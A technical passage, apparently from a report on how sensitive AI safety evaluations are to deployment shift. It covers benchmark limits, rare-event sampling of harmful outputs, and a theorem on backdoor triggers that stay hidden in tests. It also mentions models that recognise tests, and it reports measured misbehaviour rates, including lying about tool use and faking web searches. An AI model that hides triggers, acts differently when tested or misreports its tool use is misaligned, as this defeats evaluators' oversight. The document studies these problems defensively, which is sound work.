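The worst-subpopulation measure is equivalent to a density-ratio limit. Li and colleagues define a subpopulation Q of share α by splitting the test distribution as P = αQ + (1 − α)Q′, where Q′ is the remainder. They also allow larger shares. Q′ cannot give any input negative probability, so αQ cannot exceed P for any input, and the density ratio Q/P is at most 1/α. Conversely, if the density ratio never exceeds 1/α, subtracting αQ from P leaves a nonnegative remainder, so Q is a subpopulation of share α.

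Tan's marginal sensitivity model adds a lower limit, so no input can become more than Γ times rarer. For a pass-or-fail score, this changes the tipping point only if p and τ add up to more than 100%. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) shows that sensitivity analysis under Tan's model is a distributionally robust optimisation problem with a particular set of allowed distributions.

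The E-value calculation gives the same limit of 10 if nothing restricts the hidden feature's effect on failure. The figure of 19.5 is higher because the E-value restricts that effect too, not because the evidence is twice as strong.

KL divergence is an average, so it needs a different link. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (Jin, Ren and Zhou, 2022) provides one by limiting an average instead of the largest odds ratio. It applies a function f that is zero at one and curves upwards to the odds ratio in Tan's model, and requires the average of the result to be at most ρ (rho).

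To carry this over to deployment, which is a step worked out here, let the test inputs be the treated group and the deployment inputs the untreated group. Tan's ratio then becomes the density ratio w of the hidden feature, among inputs with the same recorded features. The condition is

average of f(w) under P ≤ ρ

With f(w) = w ln w, the left side is the KL divergence. With f(w) = |w − 1|/2, it is the share of traffic that has to change, which is 0.9% in evaluation A and 20% in evaluation B. With f(w) = (w − 1)², it is the variance of the density ratio, which is 0.08 in A and 0.44 in B. B is sturdier than A by all three measures.

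Jin, Ren and Zhou prove that their condition also limits the divergence between the two groups' outcomes, so we can account for hidden confounders by searching for the worst nearby distribution. They take the larger of two averages, one for each group, but bounding the failure rate in deployment requires only the average over test inputs.

This condition applies separately to each combination of recorded features, so the recorded mix may change by any known amount. In the running example, the shift to 90% long conversations therefore does not count toward the limit. Once the failure rate is adjusted for that shift, the tipping point is a KL divergence of about 0.010 within conversations and within single questions. This is lower than 0.0141 because the recorded shift already raises the failure rate to 0.164%.

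A limit on the largest density ratio also limits the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence. If no ratio is above 10, the KL divergence is at most ln 10, or 2.3, and it may be far smaller, such as 0.0141. But a limit on the average does not imply a limit on the largest ratio. In one of their examples, the confounder follows a bell curve and the odds of treatment grow exponentially with it. No finite Γ covers this case, although the average is finite.

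Some measures fall between the average and the maximum. Li and colleagues discuss limits on the average of a power of the density ratio, where higher powers give more weight to the largest ratios. At the tipping point, the average cube of the ratio is 1.97 in evaluation A and 3.12 in evaluation B, so B is still sturdier. The average fourth power is 10.96 in A and 8.43 in B, so the ranking reverses. Choosing between the two powers means deciding how much a few very large ratios should matter, which an evaluator cannot determine from the test data.

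### When a few cases are extreme

Epidemiologists have faced the same choice in matched studies. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (Hasegawa and Small, 2017) re-examined a study that compared 699 drivers' phone use just before a collision with their use in an earlier period. In the most cautious of four comparisons, the association remained significant up to a Γ of 2.4. But some drivers might not have been driving in the earlier period and might always have used a landline when at home. If such a driver used a mobile phone in only one of the two periods, it must have been the one before the crash. Γ is then infinite for that driver, so the maximum Γ for the study is also infinite.

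Hasegawa and Small prove that for yes-or-no outcomes Γ can instead describe the average bias across pairs. Suppose 5 pairs in 100 are certain in this way and the other 95 are fair coin tosses. The average probability is 52.5%, which corresponds to a Γ of only 1.1.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) takes a middle course, limiting the bias in most pairs and leaving the rest unlimited. A similar bound for deployment, again derived here, sets aside a share ε (epsilon) of live traffic and assumes that no other input has a density ratio above D. Even if everything set aside fails,

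q ≤ ε + D × p

In the running example, setting aside 0.1% of traffic, which is enough to cover the customer's template, lowers the tipping point for D only from 10 to 9. Setting aside 0.5% lowers it to 5. This approach suits a product with a few unpredictable customers and many ordinary ones, provided the company can defend its estimate of ε.

Results also depend on how closely the hidden feature may track the outcome. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (Lin, Fogarty and Xu, 2026) reanalyzes a 1964 study of 36,975 pairs of smokers and non-smokers. In 122 pairs, exactly one man died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. In Rosenbaum's worst case, where the hidden trait matches the deaths perfectly, the finding fails at a Γ of 5.6. If each man's probability of having the trait is instead restricted to between 10% and 90%, the finding holds until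 Γ reaches 14.5.

If an evaluator made the same assumption in the running example, at most 90% of failing inputs and at least 10% of passing inputs would have the hidden feature. The odds of failure could then rise by a factor of less than nine, so no Γ would overturn the conclusion. With limits of 1% and 99%, the tipping point would be 11.2, close to the original 10.1. The wider margin under the first assumption is unsafe to rely on here because only 1% of test prompts contain a pasted document, so the assumption excludes the feature that overturned the conclusion.

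### What each measure asks of the user

| Measure | What it limits | What may stay hidden | Can deployment include inputs the test could not contain? | What the user must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Γ | The odds of selection between two similar inputs | A feature that predicts failure perfectly | No | How strongly deployment might favour one similar input over another |
| Density ratio or worst subpopulation | How much more common any input becomes | A feature that predicts failure perfectly | No | The largest increase, or the smallest group that might become all of the traffic |
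| E-value | A feature's density ratio and its effect on failure | A feature of limited strength | Yes, if the test covered the same values of the feature and they fail equally often | How strong both associations might be |
| KL divergence or s-value | The average log density ratio | Extreme changes in a small share of traffic | No | How far the whole mix might move |
| Transport distance | The cost of altering inputs | Changes to the inputs themselves | Yes | Which alterations are small |

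The last row covers the measure that Blanchet and colleagues use for altered inputs. It can't be computed for the running example without a distance between prompts.

*Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies* (Huang, Soriano and Pimentel, 2023) recommends setting a limit on the largest error if the researcher can say how strong confounding might be for any one subject, and on the variance if the researcher can judge the average strength of confounding. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators results in more informative bounds* (Huang and Pimentel, 2022) points out that the largest error depends on outliers and can be infinite.

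The best measure for a safety evaluation depends on what the company knows about its users. If it knows that no kind of request will become more than five times as common, it can use the density ratio. If it expects most traffic to resemble the test but cannot predict what a few customers will do, an average or the bound with a share of traffic set aside is easier to defend. The E-value suits a suspicion about a specific feature, such as pasted documents, when someone can estimate how common the feature will be and how much it raises the failure rate. Γ suits a comparison between inputs that look alike on everything the evaluators recorded, especially when attackers may be choosing among them.

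## When the evaluation saw no failures or never covered the case

Every tipping point so far has been calculated from observed failures. Giving failing prompts more weight raises the estimated failure rate, but if no prompt failed, the estimate stays at zero whatever the weights. Γ, the largest density ratio, the E-value and the KL divergence at the tipping point are then all infinite. A developer who tested only five prompts and saw no failures could truthfully report that no reweighting of the results would overturn the conclusion.

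### A perfect score on 520 prompts

Starting from an upper confidence limit instead of the observed rate avoids this. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model fails on none of them, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or 0.57%, as Kaur calculates. With τ at 1%, the upper limits give the following tipping points.

| Test result | Upper limit | Γ | E-value | KL divergence |
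|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 520 | 0.57% | 1.7 | 2.9 | 0.0013 |
| 10 failures in 10,000 | 0.17% | 5.9 | 11.2 | 0.0095 |
| 0 failures in 10,000 | 0.03% | 34 | 66 | 0.025 |

The perfect score on 520 prompts is easier to overturn than the running example with its ten failures. When a test of n prompts finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n, so the tipping point for the density ratio is close to n × τ/3, where τ is the threshold. With τ at 1%, 299 prompts without a failure barely meet the threshold and leave no margin for shift. Raising the tipping point to ten takes 2,995 prompts without a failure.

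Near-paraphrases among the prompts reduce the margin further. If the 520 prompts came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the limit would be about 0.82% and Γ about 1.2 under the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for such data.

### What a clean benchmark can certify

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a reviewer is deciding whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, so it multiplies the odds in favour of that rate by about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean run multiplies the odds by only 1.3, because most models with either rate would pass.

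| Unacceptable harm rate | Clean prompts needed for a 5% chance of missing it | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. That is plenty to test for a harm rate of 1% but too few for 0.1%. Even with 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot double the odds if the harm rate in question is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for such rare harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

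These sample sizes don't account for shift. With a tenfold margin for shift, 100,000 prompts without a failure can support a threshold no lower than about 0.03%.

Skilled attackers can obtain the same evidence with far less testing. Suppose a red team, people who deliberately try to make the model misbehave, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. Getting the same increase from a benchmark would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, at a harm rate of 0.1%. A team that succeeds against 90% of both unsafe and safe models provides no evidence when it fails. Developers therefore need to measure a red team's success rate on models they already know to be unsafe, but Kaur finds that almost none report it.

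### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

Evaluations that take one response per prompt miss failures that occur only occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When the team drew 10,000 random responses to each request, the model gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

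Drawing 10,000 responses to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so the team used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by weakening the internal signal that leads it to refuse, and sampled from that version instead. If the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful response, that response counted as a thousandth of a failure. This is the same density-ratio reweighting as before, but the team could calculate the ratios exactly because they had both models.

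The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. But the comparison excluded requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful response, so it did not check the method on the rarest failures. The method also needs access to the model's weights and depends on an automated judge. The team tested it only on single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

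Their results on rewording are the most relevant to deployment shift. They had another model rewrite each request in 25 ordinary ways, without attempting a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful response was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A test that used only the original wording would almost certainly have found no harmful responses, even in a sample of thousands.

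Angell and colleagues also used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict how bad the worst of the others would be. But they split the requests at random, so both groups came from the same distribution. The experiment shows that the method can extrapolate to more prompts of the same sort, which is a sampling problem.

Other researchers approach the same task differently. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but repeatedly shift the sampling towards partial responses that look likely to become harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by dividing the path to a rare event into stages. If one in ten of the attempts that reach each of five stages passes it, the overall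 probability is 1 in 100,000, but passing each stage is common enough to measure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) studies agents and notes that training a model to find rare events is hard because ordinary runs contain so few examples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

These methods can replace an uninformative failure rate of zero with a small positive rate, which an evaluator can use to calculate a finite tipping point. They do not show which inputs users will send.

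Developers can often fix a failure once they have seen it, so they may care more about kinds of failure that have not yet appeared. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop testing. They tried the method on recorded coding-agent sessions, which they had sorted into 538 kinds of failure. Certifying that the chance of a new kind was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. The test mix can differ from deployment only if the developer knows the density ratios and those ratios have a maximum, so the method cannot account for a shift in a hidden feature.

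### Inputs the test could not contain

No set of weights can represent inputs outside the test's support, such as a type of file that the test setup could not accept. A different tipping point, worked out here, asks how much of deployment would have to be new. In the worst case the model fails on all the new inputs, while the rest of the traffic behaves as in the test. Then

q = new share + (1 − new share) × p

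and setting q equal to τ gives

new share at the tipping point = (τ − p)/(1 − p)

In the running example, this is 0.009/0.999, or about 0.9% of traffic. Starting from the upper confidence limit lowers it to 0.83%. For the clean run of 520 prompts, it is 0.43%.

Unlike the other tipping points, this one stays finite when the test finds no failures. It equals τ when p is zero, and further testing on the same distribution cannot raise it above τ. A company with a 1% threshold therefore cannot show by such tests alone that its conclusion would hold if 1% of traffic were entirely new.

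If the model fails on only a share f of the new inputs, the tipping point becomes (τ − p)/(f − p).

| Failure rate on new inputs | Share of traffic that must be new |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 18.4% |
| 1% | 100% |

If new content makes up 0.9% of live traffic, a random sample of about 330 live prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one example. A company can therefore look for new content soon after release, but a reviewer still has to recognise it as a kind of prompt the test could not have contained.

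Some kinds of live prompt may appear in the test, but only rarely. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) divides a population into people whom a study represents well, poorly or not at all. It uses ordinary weighting for the well-represented group and adds sensitivity parameters to draw conclusions about the whole population. An evaluator could divide live prompts in a similar way. Suppose 90% resemble the bulk of the test and fail 0.1% of the time. Another 9.5% belong to a kind that appeared in only 75 test prompts, none of which failed, so the upper limit on their failure rate is 3.9%. The remaining 0.5% are new and might all fail. The overall failure rate is then at most about 0.96%, just below the threshold.

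To get a tighter bound for new conditions, the evaluator has to assume something about how the model behaves there. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) studies this problem using trials of small loans. To predict the effect in Bosnia, it uses trials from six other countries, but nine features of the lending environment might matter. Six countries provide only five independent comparisons, so at least four combinations of the features' effects remain unknown. Adding households within each country makes the existing comparisons more precise but does not add a new one.

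The same difficulty arises when evaluators test product features only in certain combinations. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of prompts in plain chat and 0.7% with both web browsing and long-term memory, and the company wants to release it with browsing alone. If each feature adds a fixed amount to the failure rate, and neither lowers it, the rate with browsing alone is between 0.1% and 0.7%. But the features might interact. If each alone added 0.9 percentage points but the two together added only 0.6, the test would still show 0.7%, while the rate with browsing alone would be 1%.

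Boyarsky and colleagues suggest assuming a limit on the interaction's size relative to the separate effects, then varying that limit. In this example, the conclusion holds as long as the interaction is less than 1.33 times the smaller separate effect. Testing browsing by itself would be better than relying on an assumed limit.

### Missing groups and uniform samples

Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, shows that when an experiment leaves out part of a population, the resulting error equals the missing group's share of the population multiplied by the difference between that group's average treatment effect and everyone else's. The new-content formula has the same form, with failure rates in place of treatment effects.

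Huang's example is an experiment that gave cash grants to young adults in northern Uganda. Among participants, the grants increased vocational training by an estimated 337 hours. Weighting participants by recorded traits to match the region's wider population lowered the estimate to 207 hours. But everyone in the experiment had completed an application and passed a screening. If motivation or family connections affect how much people gain from a grant, the experiment includes nobody who lacks them, so it can't show how much such people would gain. Measuring more traits of the participants would not help.

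Huang summarises the risk with an overlap robustness value, which depends on two quantities: the missing group's share of the population, and the share of the variation in individual effects that group membership explains. The value is the level at which the two, if equal, would reduce the effect to zero. It is 37% for training and 18% for earnings. Huang warns that it describes only one combination of the two quantities, which matters a great deal for rare failures. The running example has a value of about 22%, yet 0.9% of traffic is enough to overturn the conclusion if the new inputs always fail. A safer guide is the missing group's share multiplied by the difference between its failure rate and that of the tested inputs.

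Huang also suggests a more practical method, which is to pretend that a group in the data was missing. Suppose the evaluators had left pasted documents out of the running example. The observed failure rate would have been 0.05%, and with documents in 20% of live prompts, the error would have been 0.20 × (5% − 0.05%), or 0.99 percentage points, which is enough to cross the threshold. If they had left out long conversations, which make up 90% of use, the error would have been 0.90 × (0.18% − 0.02%), or 0.14 points, about a seventh of the distance to the threshold. Evaluators can repeat this for every group they recorded, but a group that nobody thought to test may be worse than any of them.

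Leaving out the pasted documents also makes the evaluation look twice as robust, even though it then has no information about the inputs that will push the model over the threshold. Huang explains this paradox. The remaining 9,900 prompts contain five failures, so Γ at the tipping point rises from 10.1 to 20. If the evaluators removed every prompt on which the model failed, Γ would be infinite.

Earlier researchers had noticed the same pattern in experiments, where results from more uniform samples appeared to generalise better. Huang's explanation is that the total variation in a population is fixed, so any variation missing from a study's sample remains in the population the study is meant to describe. A uniform sample gives robust conclusions about the narrow group it represents, which may be a small part of that population. For the same reason, a developer could improve a reported Γ by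 dropping difficult prompts from the test. Readers need to know what each test covered before they can compare two values of Γ.

### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves how wrong an evaluation can be when a model misbehaves only in the presence of a hidden trigger. The result uses four quantities:

- ε is the largest possible share of test inputs that contain the trigger.
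- δ is the smallest possible share of deployment inputs that contain it.
- L is the difference between the model's average loss on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it, where loss runs from 0 to 1.
- m is the number of test inputs, drawn independently from the evaluation distribution.

Here ε has nothing to do with the share of traffic set aside in an earlier bound. Srivastava considers two models, one safe and one with the trigger, and shows that any method of estimating deployment risk from the test outputs must have an average error, on at least one of them, of at least

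(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The two models respond identically to every input without the trigger. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the test inputs contains it, and the evaluator cannot tell the models apart. In that case, the estimate will be on the wrong side of the midpoint between their deployment risks half the time. Those risks differ by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side is off by at least δL/2, and the expected error is at least δL/4.

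Suppose the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 test inputs and 20% of deployment inputs, the model always fails when it appears and never otherwise, and the evaluators use 10,000 prompts. Then (1 − ε)^m is 0.905, and the error is at least 0.05 × 0.905, or 4.5 percentage points, well above a threshold of 1%. This bound somewhat understates the error. If the risk is either 0% or 20% and the test cannot distinguish them, any estimate has an average error of at least 10 points across the two models. The evaluators would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of drawing the trigger at least once.

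The size of this error comes from the ratio of δ to ε, which is 20,000 in the example. If no input could be more than ten times as common in deployment as in the evaluation, δ could be at most 10ε, and with 10,000 prompts the bound could not exceed about 0.009 percentage points. The theorem describes what can happen when no one assumes a limit on the density ratio, so it does not conflict with the Rosenbaum bound or the E-value.

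The bound also applies only to evaluators who draw inputs passively from P. In one of Srivastava's examples, developers test a self-driving car on very few snowy roads and then sell it to someone in a snowy region. If the developers thought of snow, they could test the car on more snowy roads.

For evaluators who choose their inputs freely, Srivastava proves a separate bound of (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is only about 0.0002 percentage points in the numerical example. The proof scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so on average it is no more common in deployment than in the test. To make the trigger common in deployment but still out of the evaluator's reach, Srivastava has to assume that it works like a password, which the deployment environment can produce but the evaluator cannot feasibly guess. This assumption is plausible for a deliberately planted backdoor, but less so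 for snow or pasted documents, which an evaluator can recreate once someone thinks of them.

Srivastava also considers evaluators who can use a probe inside the model to detect the trigger. Under the theorem, estimating the risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence requires about 1.5 million samples from deployment and as many from the test, if the probe is right 90% of the time both on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it. Even that may be too few, because the proof relies on every test sample being informative about losses on triggered inputs, and hardly any test inputs contain the trigger. A company that could score live responses directly would need fewer than 20,000 of them for the same precision.

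The theorem is about models that could exist, and Srivastava says it does not imply that typical trained models have such triggers. The paper does not measure ε or δ for any real system. The proof also assumes that the unsafe model shows no sign of its trigger on any other input. A real model that fails on long pasted documents will probably also fail sometimes on medium-length ones, which gives evaluators a warning. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them would come closer to meeting the assumption.

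A trigger that is common in deployment is also easy to find there. If 20% of live inputs contain it, a random sample of 14 live responses has a 95% chance of including at least one.

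## How large real deployment shifts are

A tipping point of ten is reassuring only if deployment is unlikely to multiply the failure rate by ten. Evaluators can't judge how likely that is from the test results, so they need evidence of how much deployment tends to differ from testing. They can look for it in the features they recorded, data from other fields, or a company's earlier releases.

### Using recorded features as a yardstick

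Medical researchers often choose a value of Γ by informal benchmarking, which means pretending that a recorded feature was hidden and measuring how much it would have mattered. *When the Propensity Model Is Wrong* (Vízner, 2026) sets out the steps for Tan's version of Γ. The researcher estimates each person's odds of treatment from all the recorded features, then drops one feature and estimates the odds again. The benchmark for that feature is the largest factor by which any person's estimated odds rise or fall. The researcher repeats this for every feature and takes the largest benchmark as a plausible Γ.

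For deployment, density ratios replace the odds of treatment. In the running example, long conversations make up 50% of the test and 90% of use. Suppose that the evaluators also recorded topic, that medical prompts rise from 10% of the test to 15% of use among both long and short conversations, and that topic has no effect on failure.

| Feature dropped | Largest rise in a weight | Largest fall in a weight | Benchmark on Tan's scale |
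|---|---|---|---|
| Type of conversation | 1.8 times | 5 times | 5 |
| Medical topic | 1.5 times | 1.06 times | 1.5 |

The benchmark of 5 is below 6.1, the tipping point after adjustment for conversation type, so a hidden feature as strong as the strongest recorded one could raise the failure rate to 0.82% at most. On Rosenbaum's scale, however, the same feature has a Γ of 1.8/0.2 = 9, which is above the tipping point of 6.2. The benchmark of 5 comes from single questions becoming rarer. If the evaluators assume only that hidden features make no input more than 1.8 times as common, the failure rate cannot exceed 0.30%. An evaluator who benchmarks Γ has to say which of these assumptions the benchmark supports.

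Slics (2026) points out in *Applying Informal Benchmarking to the f-Sensitivity Model* that informal benchmarking assumes no hidden feature is stronger than the strongest recorded one. The pasted documents violate this assumption because they are 20 times as common in deployment.

The result can also depend on one extreme observation. Slics simulated two features whose average effects on selection differed only about 1.5-fold. The benchmark for Γ was 7.1 for the feature with a strong effect in a small group and 1.8 for the other. Slics instead proposes a benchmark based on KL divergence, which averages over the whole sample and so can understate strong effects in small groups. When a strong effect was confined to rare values of a feature, the KL benchmark was only 0.036. It rose to 0.186 as the same effect moved to more common values, while the benchmark for Γ stayed near 5.7.

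With many recorded features, the researcher needs a statistical model to estimate the odds, and a poor model can make the benchmark too small. Vízner simulated 5,000 people whose chance of treatment followed a U-shaped curve in one feature, then fitted a model that allowed only straight-line effects. This shrank the estimated effects of every feature, including those modeled correctly. The benchmark was lower than with a correct model, the gap grew as the curve became steeper, and the standard checks did not detect the problem. Something similar could happen if users sent more very short and very long prompts than the test contained and a developer fitted a model that allowed only a steady trend with length. Vízner recommends fitting a more flexible model and treating any rise in the benchmark as a sign that the original benchmark was too low.

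Both works are bachelor's theses that use simulated data, but the weaknesses they describe follow from how the method works. Informal benchmarking takes little effort and is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If the benchmark exceeds the tipping point, a hidden feature no stronger than a recorded one might overturn the conclusion. A benchmark below the tipping point gives little information about features unlike the recorded ones.

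### Measured differences between settings

Another way to judge a tipping point is to compare it with differences between real populations. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (Spini, 2021) does this for a 2008 Oregon lottery that let uninsured people on low incomes enrol in Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Winning the lottery reduced the chance of having out-of-pocket medical expenses by 5.8 percentage points. The effect might differ in another state because different people would enrol.

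Spini describes participants by six yes-or-no traits: being white, female, over 50, educated beyond high school, urban, and a smoker. The smallest change in the mix of these traits that would reduce the average effect to zero has a KL divergence of 0.327. To judge whether that is large, Spini used census data to estimate the mix among eligible people in every state. The divergence from the experiment's participants was 0.127 for Oregon's own eligible population, 0.184 for Texas, 0.360 for California and 1.61 for Vermont.

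The census data did not include smoking, which served as an indicator of health. An allowance for smoking can be added to the KL divergence in the recorded traits, because the total divergence equals that divergence plus the average divergence in smoking among people with the same recorded traits. With no allowance, Spini found that 24 states stayed below 0.327. Adding 20% of the recorded divergence, since one trait was missing and five were recorded, left 19 states. Adding 100% left Oregon, Washington and Colorado.

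A state with a distance above 0.327 might still benefit from the programme, since only the worst mix at that distance removes the effect. But the comparison ignores sampling error. Spini advises researchers to focus on the lower confidence limit of the tipping point, which is about 0.16 here. By that standard, only Oregon, Washington and Colorado pass, even without an allowance for smoking.

A company could make the same comparison between past products or groups of customers. In the running example, the change in conversation type has a KL divergence of 0.37, so a 20% allowance for hidden features is 0.074. The tipping point after adjustment is about 0.010, so the conclusion is guaranteed to hold only if the hidden shift is less than 3% as large as the recorded one. Evaluation B, with its 10% failure rate and 30% threshold, has a tipping point of 0.154, so its conclusion would hold under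 the 20% allowance if the recorded shift left its failure rate unchanged.

Measured differences are better evidence than a guess, and this method suits companies that have logs from many settings. But the allowance for missing features is still a convention, and the Oregon data don't show whether 20% or 100% is more accurate.

### Predicting hidden shift from observed shift

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, looked for evidence on how much unseen shift to allow for. They examined 680 studies at 65 sites, from projects in which many teams repeated the same experiments. Adjusting for participants' recorded traits did not remove all the differences between sites, so unseen features had shifted too. But relative to how much each quantity normally varies, the unseen shift was usually no larger than the observed one.

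Given this result, evaluators could try assuming that hidden features can move the failure rate by as many standard deviations as the observed features shift. In this report's rough calculation for the running example, the share of long conversations rises by 40 percentage points, or 0.8 standard deviations. The failure rate has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so a hidden shift of the same size could raise it by 2.5 points. After adjustment, a rise of only about 0.26 standard deviations is enough to cross the threshold. The pasted documents moved the failure rate by 0.94 points, or 0.30 standard deviations, which was within the rule's limit of 0.8 but still enough to overturn the conclusion. When failures are rare, a hidden shift that is ordinary by this measure can still multiply the failure rate by ten.

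The rule also requires an assumption about where shifts come from. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler explain their finding with a model in which random changes affect recorded and unrecorded features alike. This is plausible when one university's students differ from another's in many small ways, but much less so when attackers search for prompts that make a model fail, or when a company adds a tool that changes one unrecorded feature in every session but no recorded ones.

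Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, apply the finding to consumer research, where companies now ask language models to play the part of customers. The problem is close to that of a safety evaluation built from model-written prompts. A simulated panel can contain the wrong people, or the right people giving the wrong answers, and Tigre and Souto test for these separately. To check the people, they train a classifier to tell simulated profiles from real customers and use it to calculate weights. The effective sample size is then

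(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

If this is more than 10% of the panel, they consider the overlap adequate. If it is below 1%, they advise abandoning the panel. Citing the 680 studies, they treat poor overlap as an early warning that the answers may be wrong too. They recommend interviewing real customers from the groups concerned.

The pasted documents in the running example would pass this check, with an effective sample size of 21% of the test. Passing is reasonable if the evaluators recorded the documents, because reweighting would then reveal the failure rate of 1.04%. If nobody recorded them, the classifier could not account for them.

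Tigre and Souto also simulated surveys in which people's decision to respond depended on the answer they would have given. Their correction for people missing from the survey then failed almost completely, with 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value in at most 0.2% of runs. Attackers' choice of prompts also depends on the outcome. The cheap checks in this framework can justify rejecting a panel, but accepting one also requires answers from real people. Evaluators who simulate users should likewise compare at least some results with live traffic.

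### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far of how large these shifts are for a language model. The researchers took users' conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. They used the share of replies with a given fault to forecast how often it would occur after release. They then graded real conversations with the new model the same way and compared the observed rate with the forecast.

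The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the others. All came from the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. An automated grader checked each final reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, encouragement of emotional dependence and lying about tool use. The data came from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with file attachments.

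The team registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 before the release. Afterwards they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the day after registering those forecasts. The first hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The team scored each forecast by how surprising the observed number of cases was under it. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, and the test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

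The simulation failed partly because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which made a prediction of "no change" hard to beat. The simulation had a smaller error than that prediction for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

The second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat forecasts from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had caused earlier models to misbehave. It did so in 6 of the 9 categories that could be compared (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not call this confirmation, because they corrected an error in the competing forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Before that correction, the p-value was 0.006. The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. An automated search found none, but concluding that none exceeded this rate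 assumes that the search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample.

Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the rate changes that were at least 1.5-fold. In the categories that the difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases, while the prompts were right in 7. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

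| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Observed | Previous model | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 | 21 times too low |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 3.5 times too low |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 | 3.0 times too low |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 | 2.5 times too low |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 | 1.04 times too low |
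| Conceals uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 244.0 | 1.4 times too high |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast a large fall from the previous model's rate, but the rate rose by a factor of 3.2, so assuming no change would have been more accurate. The simulation was much more useful for predicting the rate of lying about tools, where it correctly forecast a threefold rise.

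Forecasts that are too low matter most for safety, and 12 of the 20 were too low. Calculator hacking was the only one off by more than a factor of four. Errors for earlier releases reached about a factor of four. For GPT-5.2, the simulation forecast 6.2 cases of help with violent wrongdoing per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 24.9.

### Changed conversations and imperfect simulation

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed since the previous release, or because the simulation does not behave like the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by running GPT-5.4 in the simulation twice, once on old conversations with GPT-5.2 and once on new ones with GPT-5.4. Both runs used the same model and simulation, so the difference between them comes from the change in conversations. The simulation's faults account for the difference between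 the second run and the real replies.

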